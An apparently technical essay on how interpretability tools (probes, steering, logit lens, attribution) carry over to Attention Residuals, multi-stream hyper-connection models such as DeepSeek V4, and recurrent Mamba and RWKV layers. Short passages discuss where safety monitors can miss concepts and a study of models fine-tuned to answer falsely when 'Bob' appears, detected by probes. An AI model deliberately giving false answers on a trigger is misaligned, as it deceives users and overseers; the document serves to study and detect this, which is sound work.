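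Existing software may also record the wrong vector. In the Kimi Team's example code, a layer returns the list of completed blocks together with the current partial sum. A program that expects one vector per layer could easily save only the partial sum, which restarts in each block and leaves out everything before that block.

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders should still work, because they need only a vector. Researchers can train them on $h_l$, on a stored block or on a single sublayer's output. But they can conclude less from a failed probe. If the stream at some depth of a standard model doesn't hold a concept in any form at any position, later layers can't use that concept unless they recompute it from what the stream does hold. In an AttnRes model, the concept may be missing from $h_l$ because sublayer $l$ gave low weight to the block that holds it, and a later sublayer can still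 read that block. A convincing negative result would have to cover all the stored vectors. In K3 that is up to nine vectors per token, or 64,512 numbers instead of 7,168.

In practice, $h_l$ may still change gradually with depth. The Kimi Team examined the weights given to earlier outputs in a 16-layer model and found that each sublayer usually gave the most weight to the output just before it. The embedding also kept some weight throughout, especially in the inputs to attention, and a few sublayers gave weight to much earlier outputs. If larger models behave similarly, a concept that a probe finds in one sublayer's input will often be in the next sublayer's input too.

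### Steering a stored vector

In an AttnRes model, no skip path carries a steering vector from one layer's input to the next. A vector added to $h_l$ affects later layers only by changing sublayer $l$'s output. For a lasting effect, the steering vector has to be added to a stored vector instead.

In the toy model, the two edits move A's lead in opposite directions. Adding $(0, 1)$ to the MLP's input makes the MLP write an extra $(0.5, -0.5)$, which raises A's lead by 0.5 with an output weight of 0.5. Adding $(0, 1)$ to the head's stored write after the MLP has run lowers A's lead by 0.3, if the weights stay the same. In the standard toy model, a single edit before the MLP has both kinds of effect, and they cancel exactly.

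In Block AttnRes, the natural place to add the vector is the partial sum. It then stays there for the rest of the block and becomes part of the stored total, which each later layer weights when it computes its input. If a layer gives that block almost no weight, the edit will barely change the layer's input. An analyst could instead add the vector to every stored source. Since the weights sum to one, this would shift the next layer's input by exactly that vector if the weights didn't change. Later outputs wouldn't include the vector, so the analyst would have to add it to those as well.

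Any edit to a stored vector can also change the depth weights. Su's count suggests a way to limit this in K3, which has 186 depth queries that vary the mixture. These queries span at most 186 of the 7,168 dimensions, so an analyst could remove the part of a steering vector that lies in their span before adding it. The edit could then affect the weights only by changing the stored vector's length. A random steering vector would lose only about 2.6% of its squared length, though a direction that represents a real concept might lose more.

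Su's variant of AttnRes computes the keys from only the last part of each vector, so editing the other coordinates doesn't change the weights that the layer reading the vector gives to earlier outputs. With keys a quarter of the full width, a 4-billion-parameter model reached a lower validation loss (2.706) than with standard AttnRes (2.738).

Choosing a steering multiplier may become easier, because a vector of fixed length should no longer lose influence steadily with depth. The Kimi Team found that the outputs of its AttnRes model grew only within each block and then fell back. The effect on steering is still untested. *Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (2026) uses learned depth weights to spread a steering signal over several layers, but it doesn't apply those weights to the model's own outputs, so it doesn't test this effect.

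### Which weights should the logit lens use?

When a model stores several vectors, an analyst must choose how to average them before applying the logit lens. One option is to use $h_l$, but its weights suit sublayer $l$. The other is to apply the output query to the vectors that exist so far, which gives what the model would output if it stopped at that depth.

The output's weighted average of the stored vectors can favour a different answer from the MLP's input. After the toy's head has written, the stored vectors are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. Without the MLP's write, their output weights of 0.2 and 0.3 are rescaled to sum to 1, becoming 0.4 and 0.6. The average is then $(0.4, 1.2)$, which favours B. If the MLP reads the same two vectors with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, its input is $(0.7, 0.6)$, which favours A.

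The output weights are the better choice because they preserve the lens's original meaning and its connection to attribution. Leaving later sources out of a softmax multiplies all the remaining weights by the same factor, which the final normalisation removes. The lens therefore reads a partial sum of the terms in the final attribution, as it does in a standard model. With Block AttnRes, this holds only at the end of a block, because a partial sum's score changes as the sum grows.

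None of this ensures that an early block is in output coordinates. The unembedding can receive such a block directly, which might encourage the model to use those coordinates early on, but the output query can also give the block a low weight. A tuned lens could learn a correction from data for any of these vectors. The J-lens would need more care because it measures how the final vector responds to small changes, and on $h_l$ it would pick up only the effects that pass through sublayer $l$'s own output. A J-lens meant to measure a concept's lasting effect should use changes to a stored vector instead.

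### Are depth weights easier to read?

AttnRes could make models easier to interpret. Attention patterns have been useful to researchers partly because they show directly which tokens a head draws on, and depth weights show in the same way which earlier outputs a sublayer draws on. In a standard model, every earlier write is present in the stream, and the analyst has to compare input and output matrices to guess which ones matter. In an AttnRes model, a depth weight near zero is good evidence that the sublayer made little direct use of the corresponding output, unless that output vector has a very large norm.

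AttnRes layers may also do less erasure, because a layer can give an old write a low weight instead of adding its negative. Whether trained models do this is an open question, and Su's smaller models would be good ones to check.

A high weight is harder to interpret than a low one because it points to a place in the network, such as "block 3", rather than to a token whose meaning a person can recognise. In K3 a block adds up the outputs of about 23 sublayers, and its weight doesn't show which of them the reader used. The weight also doesn't measure how much a source contributes, because the model computes the softmax weights from normalised keys but applies them to the original vectors. A source with a small weight can therefore contribute the most if its vector is long enough. The Kimi Team also reports that some layers attract high weights whatever the input is, so a high weight may have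 little to do with the prompt.

Losing the single vector is the more serious change, because one vector per position is no longer guaranteed to hold everything that later layers can use. That guarantee matters most for safety monitoring, where missing a concept can be harmful. Losing unit weights matters less, because measured weights are enough for attribution and, as Hewitt argued about steering, additive updates never made the effect of an edit predictable.

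Still, Block AttnRes makes the problem more manageable, because it stores only nine vectors per token, while full AttnRes would store 187 in a model of K3's depth. An analyst who reads all nine at the end of the last block regains the guarantee that an ordinary residual stream provides. The design therefore helps with monitoring as well as saving memory, but its depth weights are less informative about individual layers.

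Developers could also accept a smaller performance gain in exchange for weights that are the same on every prompt, which would let analysts calculate the links between layers in advance. In the Kimi Team's 16-layer comparison, the standard design had a loss of 1.766 and full AttnRes had a loss of 1.737. A version of AttnRes with fixed weights had a loss of 1.749, which keeps more than half of the improvement. DenseFormer also uses fixed weights but had a loss of 1.767 in the same comparison, so the gain seems to depend on details of the design.

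## When a model has several parallel streams

A model with AttnRes stores earlier outputs separately and leaves them unchanged. *Hyper-Connections* (2024) introduced hyper-connections (HC), which also give each token several vectors, but each vector is a stream that later sublayers keep updating. DeepSeek's V4 models use a version of this design with four streams. To probe, steer or trace such a model, an analyst has to choose between a single stream, all the streams together, and the blend of streams that a particular sublayer reads.

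### Reading, writing and mixing

Let $x_{l,s}$ be stream $s$ at depth $l$ and at one token position, in a model with $n$ streams. Sublayer $l$ uses three sets of numbers:

- The read weights $r_{l,s}$ blend the streams into one vector, $h_l = \sum_s r_{l,s}\,x_{l,s}$, which is the sublayer's input.
- The write weights $w_{l,s}$ set how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives.
- The mixing matrix $M_l$, with $n$ rows and $n$ columns, exchanges content between the streams on the skip path.

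Together they give the update

$$x_{l+1,s} = \sum_{t=1}^{n} M_{l,st}\,x_{l,t} + w_{l,s}\,F_l(h_l).$$

With one stream and every weight equal to 1, this is the ordinary residual update. The model computes most of these weights from the current streams, so they differ from token to token. The attention or MLP block still works on a vector of the usual width, which keeps the extra computation small.

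*Depth Memory* (2026) interprets the design as a memory over depth, in which the write weights are the address where the model stores an output and the read weights are the address it looks up. Outputs stored at overlapping addresses add together, so a later layer can't retrieve just one of them.

*mHC* (Xie, Wei et al., 2025) showed that unrestricted mixing matrices make large models unstable. A sublayer's output passes through a mixing matrix at each later sublayer, so its final size depends on the product of dozens of matrices. In a 27-billion-parameter model, these products amplified signals by up to 3,000 times, and the training loss jumped at around step 12,000.

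Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) address this by allowing no negative entries in the mixing matrix and making every row and column sum to one. Each new stream is then a weighted average of the old streams, so mixing can't make it longer than the longest of them. The column sums ensure that mixing divides each old stream among the new ones without adding to it or losing any of it. A product of such matrices has the same properties, so they hold over any number of layers. The identity matrix also meets these conditions, but it would stop all exchange between streams. mHC also keeps read weights between 0 and 1 and write weights between 0 and 2, which prevents cancellation between positive and negative weights.

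In practice, mHC makes the entries positive and then rescales the columns and rows in turn, 20 times. Each round ends with the rows, so the rows sum to one but the columns only approximately do, as *oHC* (2026) also points out. Xie and colleagues found that when the matrices from many layers are multiplied together, the column sums of the product reach about 1.6. *mHC-lite* (2026) avoids this error by building each matrix as a weighted average of permutation matrices, so its rows and columns sum to exactly one.

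With four streams, the 27-billion-parameter mHC model scored 51.0 on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, compared with 48.9 for HC and 43.8 for a standard model. On MMLU, mHC scored 63.4, HC 63.0 and the standard model 59.0. Training the mHC model took 6.7% longer than training with a single stream.

DeepSeek then adopted mHC in two much larger models, which also use a form of compressed attention. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active per token, and V4-Flash has 284 billion, with 13 billion active. Raschka reports that each stream has 7,168 numbers in Pro and 4,096 in Flash, and that both models begin by copying the embedding into all four streams.

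### The sum over streams is still additive

Let $S_l$ be the sum of all the streams at depth $l$. Adding up the update over $s$ gives

$$S_{l+1} = \sum_{t}\Big(\sum_{s} M_{l,st}\Big)x_{l,t} + \Big(\sum_s w_{l,s}\Big)F_l(h_l).$$

The first bracket is a column sum, which equals one, so the mixing matrix disappears. Writing $W_l$ for the total write weight, we get

$$S_{l+1} = S_l + W_l\,F_l(h_l), \qquad S_L = n\,x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1} W_i\,F_i(h_i).$$

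So an mHC model still contains a running sum. Each layer's output enters the sum with a weight that depends on the token, and no later layer changes that weight. This is exact in mHC-lite, where the columns sum to exactly one, and approximate in mHC.

But sublayers don't read this sum. Suppose the toy model has two streams, both starting at $(1, 0)$, and the head writes $(0, 2)$ to stream 1 only. The streams are now $(1, 2)$ and $(1, 0)$, and their sum is $(2, 2)$. If the MLP reads only stream 1, the second coordinate of its input is 2 and it outputs $(1, -1)$, as in the original toy. If it reads only stream 2, that coordinate is 0 and it outputs $(0, 0)$, although the sum is the same in both cases.

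Let the MLP read stream 1. On the skip path, each stream keeps three quarters of its own content and takes a quarter of the other's, which gives $(1, 1.5)$ and $(1, 0.5)$. The sum is still $(2, 2)$. Each stream then receives half of the MLP's output, so the final streams are $(1.5, 1)$ and $(1.5, 0)$. They add up to $(3, 1)$, as the formula predicts:

$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0, 2) + 1\,(1, -1) = (3, 1).$$

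### How V4 merges its streams

The unembedding takes one vector, so the model must first merge its streams. The original *Hyper-Connections* design sums them before the final normalisation. If a model with mHC's constraints did the same, the output would depend on the sum $S_L$, and direct logit attribution would need only the total write weight of each sublayer. In the original design, the columns of the mixing matrices need not sum to one, so an analyst also has to track how later mixing rescales each write.

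According to Raschka, DeepSeek-V4 instead combines its four streams in a separate learned step after the last layer, followed by the final RMSNorm and the unembedding. MindStudio's *deepseek v4 adaptation design* lists the step's operations as a normalisation, a linear map, a sigmoid and a weighted reduction. The V4 code in vLLM, a program for running language models, stores a matrix for this step that maps all four streams to four numbers. The combined vector is therefore a weighted sum, $\sum_s g_s\,x_{L,s}$, whose weights $g_s$ depend on the token.

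When the output weights differ, the mixing matrices no longer drop out of the attribution. The output of sublayer $i$ reaches the final vector with the coefficient

$$k_i = g^\top M_{L-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,w_i,$$

where $g$ and $w_i$ are lists of $n$ weights. In the toy, suppose the output weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The head's write is three quarters in stream 1 and one quarter in stream 2 by the end, so its coefficient is $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$.

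| Component | Write | Coefficient | Contribution to A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $(1, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| Attention head | $(0, 2)$ | 0.65 | −1.3 |
| MLP | $(1, -1)$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sum | $(1.5, 0.8)$ | – | 0.7 |

Once an analyst has recorded the weights, attribution works as usual, with one extra coefficient per sublayer. All the heads in an attention block share that block's coefficient, so an analyst can divide the block's contribution among them as before. As with AttnRes, deleting a component and rerunning the model can change the weights as well as the component's own term.

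For the logit lens, the natural choice is to apply the model's own merging step to the streams at an earlier depth. This again gives what the model would output if it stopped there. How the streams are merged changes the result even in the toy example. After the head has written, stream 1 favours B, stream 2 favours A, and their plain sum is a tie. Merging them with the output weights of 0.8 and 0.2 gives $(1, 1.6)$, which favours B.

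However, V4 learned to compute its output weights from the final streams, so weights computed from early streams may be unsuitable. An analyst could instead use the weights from the end of the run and pass the early streams through the remaining mixing matrices. That reading is a partial sum of the final attribution, up to the last normalisation, but it requires running the rest of the model.

DeepSeek V4.1-Flash has no separate step for merging the streams. Raschka explains that each sublayer computes the read weights for the next one, and that the output uses the weights from the last sublayer. Applying the same rule at a middle layer would give the next sublayer's input, which is a blend of the streams using weights the model learned for that sublayer and not for the unembedding.

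### What trained models do with their streams

The equations allow a model to spread its information evenly across the streams, keep four copies of it, or put nearly all of it in one stream. Three studies from 2026 measured how trained models use the streams, and their results differ.

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC model with 781 million parameters and four streams, and released it as the first open model of its kind. They tested whether the streams can stand in for one another:

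1. Run the model normally, and save the streams and the mixing matrices.
2. Run it again with the saved matrices, set two streams to zero at one layer, and measure how far the predictions move from the original ones in KL divergence.
3. Restore one of the two streams from the saved run and measure how much of that divergence disappears.

Averaged over layers, restoring stream 0 or stream 2 removed 71 to 84% of the divergence, depending on which other stream stayed at zero. Restoring stream 1 removed only 58 to 67%. Peng and colleagues conclude that streams 0 and 2 are largely redundant, and that stream 3 makes up for the loss of stream 1 better than stream 1 makes up for the loss of stream 3. The streams in each pair can look similar by a standard measure of representations, so that measure alone would not have shown this difference.

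High recovery doesn't prove that one stream is a backup for the other. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each supplied half of the same signal, restoring one would halve the change and remove about 75% of the divergence, even though the model was using both halves. Setting streams to zero is also a crude intervention. Because the matrices were frozen, the model could not redirect its reads to the remaining streams.

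Peng and colleagues also patched one stream at a time, using pairs of prompts that differed in one word. Streams 0 and 2 again had the larger effects, and stream 2 kept a strong effect into the middle layers. They measured changes to the whole output distribution because the model got too few facts right for the usual test, for which only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts were suitable.

Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, found that their models used the streams much more unevenly. They trained mHC-lite models with 120 million and 360 million parameters and four streams. In the smaller model, which supplied the detailed measurements, one stream provided most of the input to the sublayers and received most of their output. Its vectors also grew much longer than those in the other streams. The researchers suggest that a small early advantage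 reinforces itself, because a stream that receives more writes becomes longer and then contributes more to later reads.

To see where interpretable features were, they trained a sparse crosscoder on the four streams at every second layer. The crosscoder describes all four streams with one list of feature activations $z$ and rebuilds each stream with its own decoder:

$$\hat{x}_{s} = D_s\,z.$$

They assigned each feature to the stream where its decoder vector was longest. In the earliest layers most features belonged to one stream, and from layer 4 onwards most belonged to the stream that layers mostly read from and wrote to. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because rebuilding a stream of long vectors takes long decoder vectors. Unless the streams are first scaled to equal length, many features will be assigned to the longest stream even if all four contain the same ones.

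The uneven use also appeared with 2, 8 and 16 streams, but was milder with 16. HC starts with identical streams, which become distinct only through training. Alimaskina and colleagues reduced the unevenness by multiplying each copy of the embedding by its own learned scales. The streams became more equal in length, and perplexity in the smaller model fell from 26.22 to 25.65.

V4-Flash is more than 2,000 times as large as that model, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens, compared with about 1.3 billion for the smaller model. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured V4-Flash's routing at all 86 sublayers on 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. The effective number of streams averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing, where 1 means one stream has all the weight and 4 means the streams have equal weight.

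No single stream dominated the whole model. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 had the largest at 36 of the 42 sublayers in layers 22 to 42. The streams also pointed in different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 after the first layer. At 38% of sublayers, the stream with the largest read weight was not the one with the largest write weight.

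Zhao and colleagues then changed the routing without retraining the model. When they dropped small weights, they scaled up the rest to keep the total constant. The last column gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics.

| Change | Perplexity | Increase | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.16 | – | 84.2 |
| Keep the 3 largest read weights | 11.42 | 2.4% | 83.8 |
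| Keep the 3 largest write weights | 11.46 | 2.7% | 84.2 |
| Keep the 2 largest read weights | 12.51 | 12.1% | 81.3 |
| Keep the 2 largest write weights | 12.72 | 14.0% | 77.6 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | 11.37 | 1.9% | 84.3 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | 15.78 | 41.4% | – |
| No mixing in any layer | 15.88 | 42.3% | 80.9 |
| Same mixing for every token in layers 0–21 | 11.18 | 0.2% | 84.0 |

An effective number of two describes how concentrated the weights are, but a sublayer may need more than two streams. Keeping only two write weights cut the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 95.8 to 58.2. A stream with a small weight can still matter if its vector is long or holds something the others lack. The stream with the least weight also changes from layer to layer, so an analyst can't ignore the same stream throughout the model.

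In the second half of V4-Flash, the matrices that mix the streams are close to the identity, and replacing them with the identity does little harm. So each stream there is nearly a separate running sum. In the first half, mixing matters a great deal, but it hardly needs to vary with the token.

This seems to conflict with Xie and colleagues, who found that the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the 0.027 reduction in loss from plain HC. One explanation is that a few early matrices provide most of the benefit. Alimaskina and colleagues trained models that used a mixing matrix only at every sixth layer and the identity at the rest. Perplexity on their main test set barely changed, from 26.22 to 25.93 in the smaller model and from 24.51 to 24.54 in the larger one, but the larger model's perplexity on web text from another source rose from 50.95 to 55.15. The 41% increase in V4-Flash shows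 that the trained model depends on early mixing, but not how well a model would do if it were trained without any.

### Do single-stream tools transfer?

Peng and colleagues write that most interpretability techniques assume a single residual stream and therefore "do not directly transfer" to models with several. This is a fair warning about software, as it is for AttnRes, but it is too strong as a claim about methods. Their patching experiment is a counterexample, because the only change it needed was to choose a stream as well as a layer.

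Most methods can transfer because hyper-connections never rotate a vector. Reading, writing and mixing only multiply whole vectors by numbers and add them up. If a head writes along some direction, that direction is the same in every stream and at every later depth. In mHC the numbers are also never negative, so a write can't change sign on the skip path, though the amount of it that a later sublayer receives can vary.

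The right vector depends on the question, and researchers have tested few of the options.

| Tool | Vector to use | What the three studies tried |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | All streams joined end to end, or one sublayer's input | Not tried |
| Sparse autoencoder | All streams joined, or one sublayer's input | Alimaskina and colleagues: a crosscoder over four streams |
| Steering vector | A separate vector for each stream | Not tried |
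| Activation patching | All streams to move the whole state, one to locate information | Peng and colleagues: one stream at a time |
| Logit lens | The streams merged as the model merges them | Not tried |
| Attribution graph | Each sublayer's input and output, with all routing frozen | Not tried |

A probe on the concatenated streams tests whether the model has some information at a given depth. As with AttnRes, a convincing negative result has to cover all the streams. A probe on their sum can also miss a concept. If one stream contains $+v$ and another contains $-v$, the two cancel in the sum, but a sublayer that reads only one of those streams can still use $v$. The concatenated vector is longer, with 16,384 numbers per token in V4-Flash and 28,672 in V4-Pro, which makes overfitting more likely. Probing a sublayer's input, which has the usual width, is a better test of whether that sublayer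 can use the information.

In DeepSeek's models, even the joined streams are not quite a complete state. In the first few layers of V4, the router chooses experts by applying a fixed hash function to the token's identity, without reading the streams. If Qasim and colleagues swapped one prompt's streams for another's at that depth, the remaining hash-routed layers would still use the experts for the original tokens. V4.1-Flash has another small exception. Each sublayer computes four read weights for the next one, and these travel outside the streams, so an exact swap would have to include them.

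A crosscoder over the streams of one layer is essentially a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the concatenated streams, since one list of activations has to reconstruct all of them. Training a separate SAE on each stream would be wasteful because the dictionaries would probably repeat many features, as SAEs at neighbouring layers do. The streams start as copies and remain partly aligned.

For steering, adding the same vector $v$ to every stream has a useful property. Since each row of the mixing matrix sums to one,

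$$\sum_t M_{st}\,(x_t + v) = \sum_t M_{st}\,x_t + v,$$

so the vector stays in every stream at full size, apart from any change in the routing itself. Each later sublayer then reads it multiplied by the sum of its read weights.

The effect of adding a vector can depend on which stream receives it. In the toy example, A leads by 0.7. With the routing fixed, adding $(0, 1)$ after the head to stream 2, which the MLP doesn't read, lowers the lead to 0.35. Adding it to stream 1 instead lowers the lead only to 0.55, because the MLP responds by raising A. Adding it to both lowers the lead to 0.2. In the later layers of V4-Flash, most sublayers read mainly from streams 2 and 3, so a vector added only to stream 0 would probably have little effect on them.

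The simplest version of contrastive activation addition for these models would average the activation difference between positive and negative prompts separately for each stream, then add each average back to its own stream. This puts the edit where the model stores the difference. This method is only a proposal. The multiplier would need retuning because editing the streams can also change the read, write and mixing weights.

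A tuned lens could be extended to map all four streams to the output at once, although a full matrix for V4-Flash would have about 67 million parameters per layer. Applying the merging step first and then an ordinary translator would need a quarter as many parameters. A J-lens would need one average Jacobian per stream, since the same vector can affect the output differently depending on which stream it is in.

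Attribution graphs need the most bookkeeping but no new principle. Analysts can train transcoders as before. On a path that uses only the skip path, the product of decoder and encoder vectors gets an extra factor,

$$r_l^\top M_{l-1}\cdots M_{i+1}\,w_i,$$

where $i$ is the source sublayer and $l$ the target. To make the model linear for one prompt, the analyst freezes four read weights, four write weights and sixteen mixing weights at each sublayer, which comes to 2,064 numbers per token in V4-Flash. The graph would leave out why the routing had those values, just as it leaves out why attention looked where it did.

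This gap may be small for the mixing matrices. When Zhao and colleagues fixed the early ones at their averages, perplexity rose by only 0.2%. An analyst could probably calculate that part of the factor once and use it for every prompt. It is less clear whether the gap is small for the read and write weights. Within a typical sequence, about 90% of tokens share the same top stream at a given sublayer, but Zhao and colleagues did not test the effect of using the same weights for every token.

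Some newer designs simplify the skip path further. Zhao and colleagues report that Tencent's Hy4-preview has four streams and fixes every mixing matrix at the identity. *GHC* (2026) calls this variant Identity Hyper-Connections. Each stream is then an exact running sum of the embedding and the sublayer outputs, with its own write weights. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next also has four branches but combines them with input-dependent gates, so an analyst would have to record those gates for every prompt.

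## When information also travels in a recurrent state

Hyper-connections and AttnRes change how a model passes information between layers. Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models, keep the usual residual connections but change how information passes from one token to the next. Instead of attention, each layer has a recurrent state, a fixed-size memory that it updates at every token. This state is outside the residual stream, so a tool that reads only the current token's stream vector can miss what the model has kept from earlier text.

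Developers use recurrent layers mainly to save memory and computation. An attention layer stores keys and values for every earlier token and compares each new token with all of them, so it needs more memory and computation as the text gets longer. A recurrent layer uses the same amount of computation for every token. Hybrid models have a few attention layers, and the rest are recurrent. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) lists Nemotron-H, Kimi Linear, Qwen3.5 and Granite-4.0-H among the released examples.

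### The state equations

A Mamba layer runs many channels in parallel. In each channel, let $u_t$ be the input at token $t$ (a single number) and $s_t$ the state (a short list of numbers). The layer computes

$$s_t = A_t \odot s_{t-1} + B_t\,u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top s_t + D\,u_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state remains, $B_t$ how the new input enters it, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. $D$ passes the current input straight to the output. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, explain that the layer computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the current token, and that every entry of $A_t$ is below 1, which stops the state from growing without limit. Mamba can therefore keep its state almost unchanged at one token and overwrite most of it at the next.

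The full layer works as follows:

1. It normalises a copy of the stream vector and projects it to the channels.
2. A short convolution mixes in the values from the last few tokens, and a non-linear function, SiLU, gives $u_t$.
3. The layer updates the state and reads out $y_t$.
4. It multiplies $y_t$ by a gate that it computes from the current token's stream vector.
5. It projects the result back to the width of the stream and adds it.

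RWKV splits each layer into a time-mixing block, which has the state, and a channel-mixing block, which resembles an MLP. In version 4 the state is a vector. In version 5 each head has a matrix, which it updates by

$$S_t = \mathrm{diag}(w)\,S_{t-1} + k_t v_t^\top.$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are key and value vectors, and $w$ is a learned decay. The head reads from the matrix by multiplying it by a third vector, which acts as a query.

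Substituting Mamba's update into itself shows how close it is to attention:

$$y_t = D\,u_t + \sum_{j \le t} \kappa_{tj}\,u_j, \qquad \kappa_{tj} = C_t^\top\big(A_t \odot \cdots \odot A_{j+1} \odot B_j\big).$$

The number $\kappa_{tj}$ is the weight that token $t$ puts on token $j$. *Towards Universality* (2024) cites earlier work that describes Mamba as implicitly attending to previous tokens in this way. But the weights can be negative, they need not sum to one, and each channel has its own set.

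We can replace the attention head in the toy model with a recurrent layer whose state is one number. At the earlier token, the layer writes 2.5 to its state. At the last token, it multiplies the state by $A_t = 0.8$ and writes nothing new, so the state becomes 2. The layer reads this out and adds $(0, 2)$ to the stream, as the head did, so the rest of the computation is unchanged.

### The state and the key-value cache

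Each Mamba layer still adds its output to the residual stream. The stream also ends at the same kind of unembedding as a transformer's, so it is in output coordinates at its final depth, and may be at earlier depths. Each layer's last projection splits into one vector per channel, so the channels' contributions can be separated. Mamba has no heads with attention patterns, which analysts of transformers often inspect first.

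In a recurrent model, the residual stream at a given depth is a complete state only if it includes the stream vectors at all positions. When the model processes a whole prompt, each layer starts with an empty recurrent state and builds it from the stream vectors it reads, so the vectors at one depth, over all positions, determine everything deeper. During generation, the model keeps only the recurrent states and the last few inputs to each convolution, not the earlier stream vectors. The current token's stream vector alone therefore doesn't determine what the next layer will write.

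A transformer's key-value cache also lies outside the current token's stream, and the next attention layer depends on it. But each cache entry comes from a single stream vector, and Qasim and colleagues recomputed the entries from those vectors. An analyst can also recompute a recurrent state, but only by running the layer in order over the stream vectors from every earlier position.

The cache also keeps a separate entry for each token, while the state blends them together. In the toy example, a state of 2 could come from 2.5 written one token ago or from 2 written just now, and an analyst can't tell which from the number alone. Editing the stream at one earlier token changes only that token's entry in the next cache, but it can change every later state in the next recurrent layer.

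Because the states have a fixed size, a monitor has a fixed amount to search, whereas a monitor for a transformer would have to search a cache that grows with every token. Apart from the convolutions' short buffers, the states contain everything the model still has from earlier text. Information that has faded from all of them is lost unless the text supplies it again.

### A first test on Mamba and RWKV

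In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) ran the first broad test of transformer interpretability tools on these models. They applied steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes without major changes, since all three work on the residual stream.

The steering experiments applied contrastive activation addition to the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had studied. They compared Mamba 2.8B with BTLM-3B, a transformer pretrained on the same text collection, and RWKV-5 7B with Llama 2 7B Chat. The second pair is less well matched because its models were trained differently.

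Steering had its largest effects in the middle layers of every model. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15 in Mamba, for survival instinct, and 0.2 in BTLM, for hallucination. Steering hardly changed sycophancy or refusal in either model. RWKV also responded less than Llama 2 on some behaviours, but more steadily, since larger multipliers did not always produce larger effects in Llama 2. Paulo and colleagues reported the best layer for each multiplier, so a user who chose a layer in advance could expect effects of at most this size.

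They also introduced state steering, which averages the difference between the states, instead of the stream vectors, for positive and negative prompts. Suppose we add a vector $v$ to the state at token $t$. If the layer's later inputs and parameters don't change, the state $k$ tokens later changes by

$$A_{t+k} \odot \cdots \odot A_{t+1} \odot v.$$

A single edit therefore persists through later tokens for as long as the layer keeps that part of its state. If every $A$ were 0.9, about 12% of the edit would remain after 20 tokens. In RWKV, Paulo and colleagues added a state vector for "Use French" minus "Write in English" once, just before the model's answer, and the model wrote its story about a dog in French. This is a selected example, so it doesn't show how often the method works.

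On the seven behaviours, state steering worked in both recurrent models. Combining it with ordinary steering had a slightly larger effect than either alone, but smaller than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that an edit to the stream already changes the state, because the layer computes its state from the stream.

The tuned lens gave better predictions than the logit lens at every layer of Mamba and RWKV-4, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. Its predictions for Mamba were worse than for Pythia at the same relative depth. Mamba uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, so its early layers decode to the input token, which also happens in some transformers.

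For the probes, they fine-tuned Mamba and BTLM on eleven yes-or-no tasks to answer wrongly whenever "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" and tested them on hard ones that mentioned "Bob". A successful probe finds the correct answer even though the model has learned to give a false one. They also trained detectors to recognise the "Bob" prompts as unusual. In both tests, a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

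| Probe | Correct answer, Mamba | Correct answer, BTLM | Unusual prompts, Mamba | Unusual prompts, BTLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Difference of means | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

On average, probes transferred slightly better in Mamba and the detectors did slightly worse, but results varied widely between tasks. Difference of means scored 0.98 on Mamba's easiest task and 0.49 on its hardest. All these probes read the residual stream, so they don't test whether the recurrent state holds more information.

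### How Mamba picks the right name

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso studied Mamba-370M, a 48-layer model, using a version of the name task that Wang, Variengien and colleagues had used on GPT-2 small. Each prompt introduces three people and then repeats two of their names. For example, if Isaac, Lucas and Lauren visit an office, and Lauren and Isaac then give someone a necklace, the model should name Lucas as the recipient. Mamba-370M gets about 96% of the prompts right.

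Activation patching carried over directly to Mamba. Replacing one layer's input at one token with its value from a prompt with a changed name had the largest effects at layers 0 and 39. Removing whole layers also pointed to these two. Path patching carried over too, because Mamba's residual stream is a plain sum.

Other steps needed new methods because a Mamba layer can move information between tokens through both its convolution and its state, while a transformer moves it only through attention. To find the layers where this movement mattered, the researchers replaced every layer's convolution values with those from the altered prompt, which also corrupted the state computed from them. They then restored one layer at a time, each time choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy was about 90%. Layers 15 and 39 were in every set of restored layers they found, and layer 0 was in only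 18% of the sets.

Since there were no attention patterns to inspect, they patched the individual slots of layer 39's convolution and its state at each token. These experiments suggest the following steps:

1. Earlier layers enrich the stream vectors at the names.
2. Layer 39's convolution copies each name's information to the token after it, where the layer writes it to its state.
3. The state carries the information to the last token.
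4. Layer 39 writes to the stream there, and later layers turn this into the answer.

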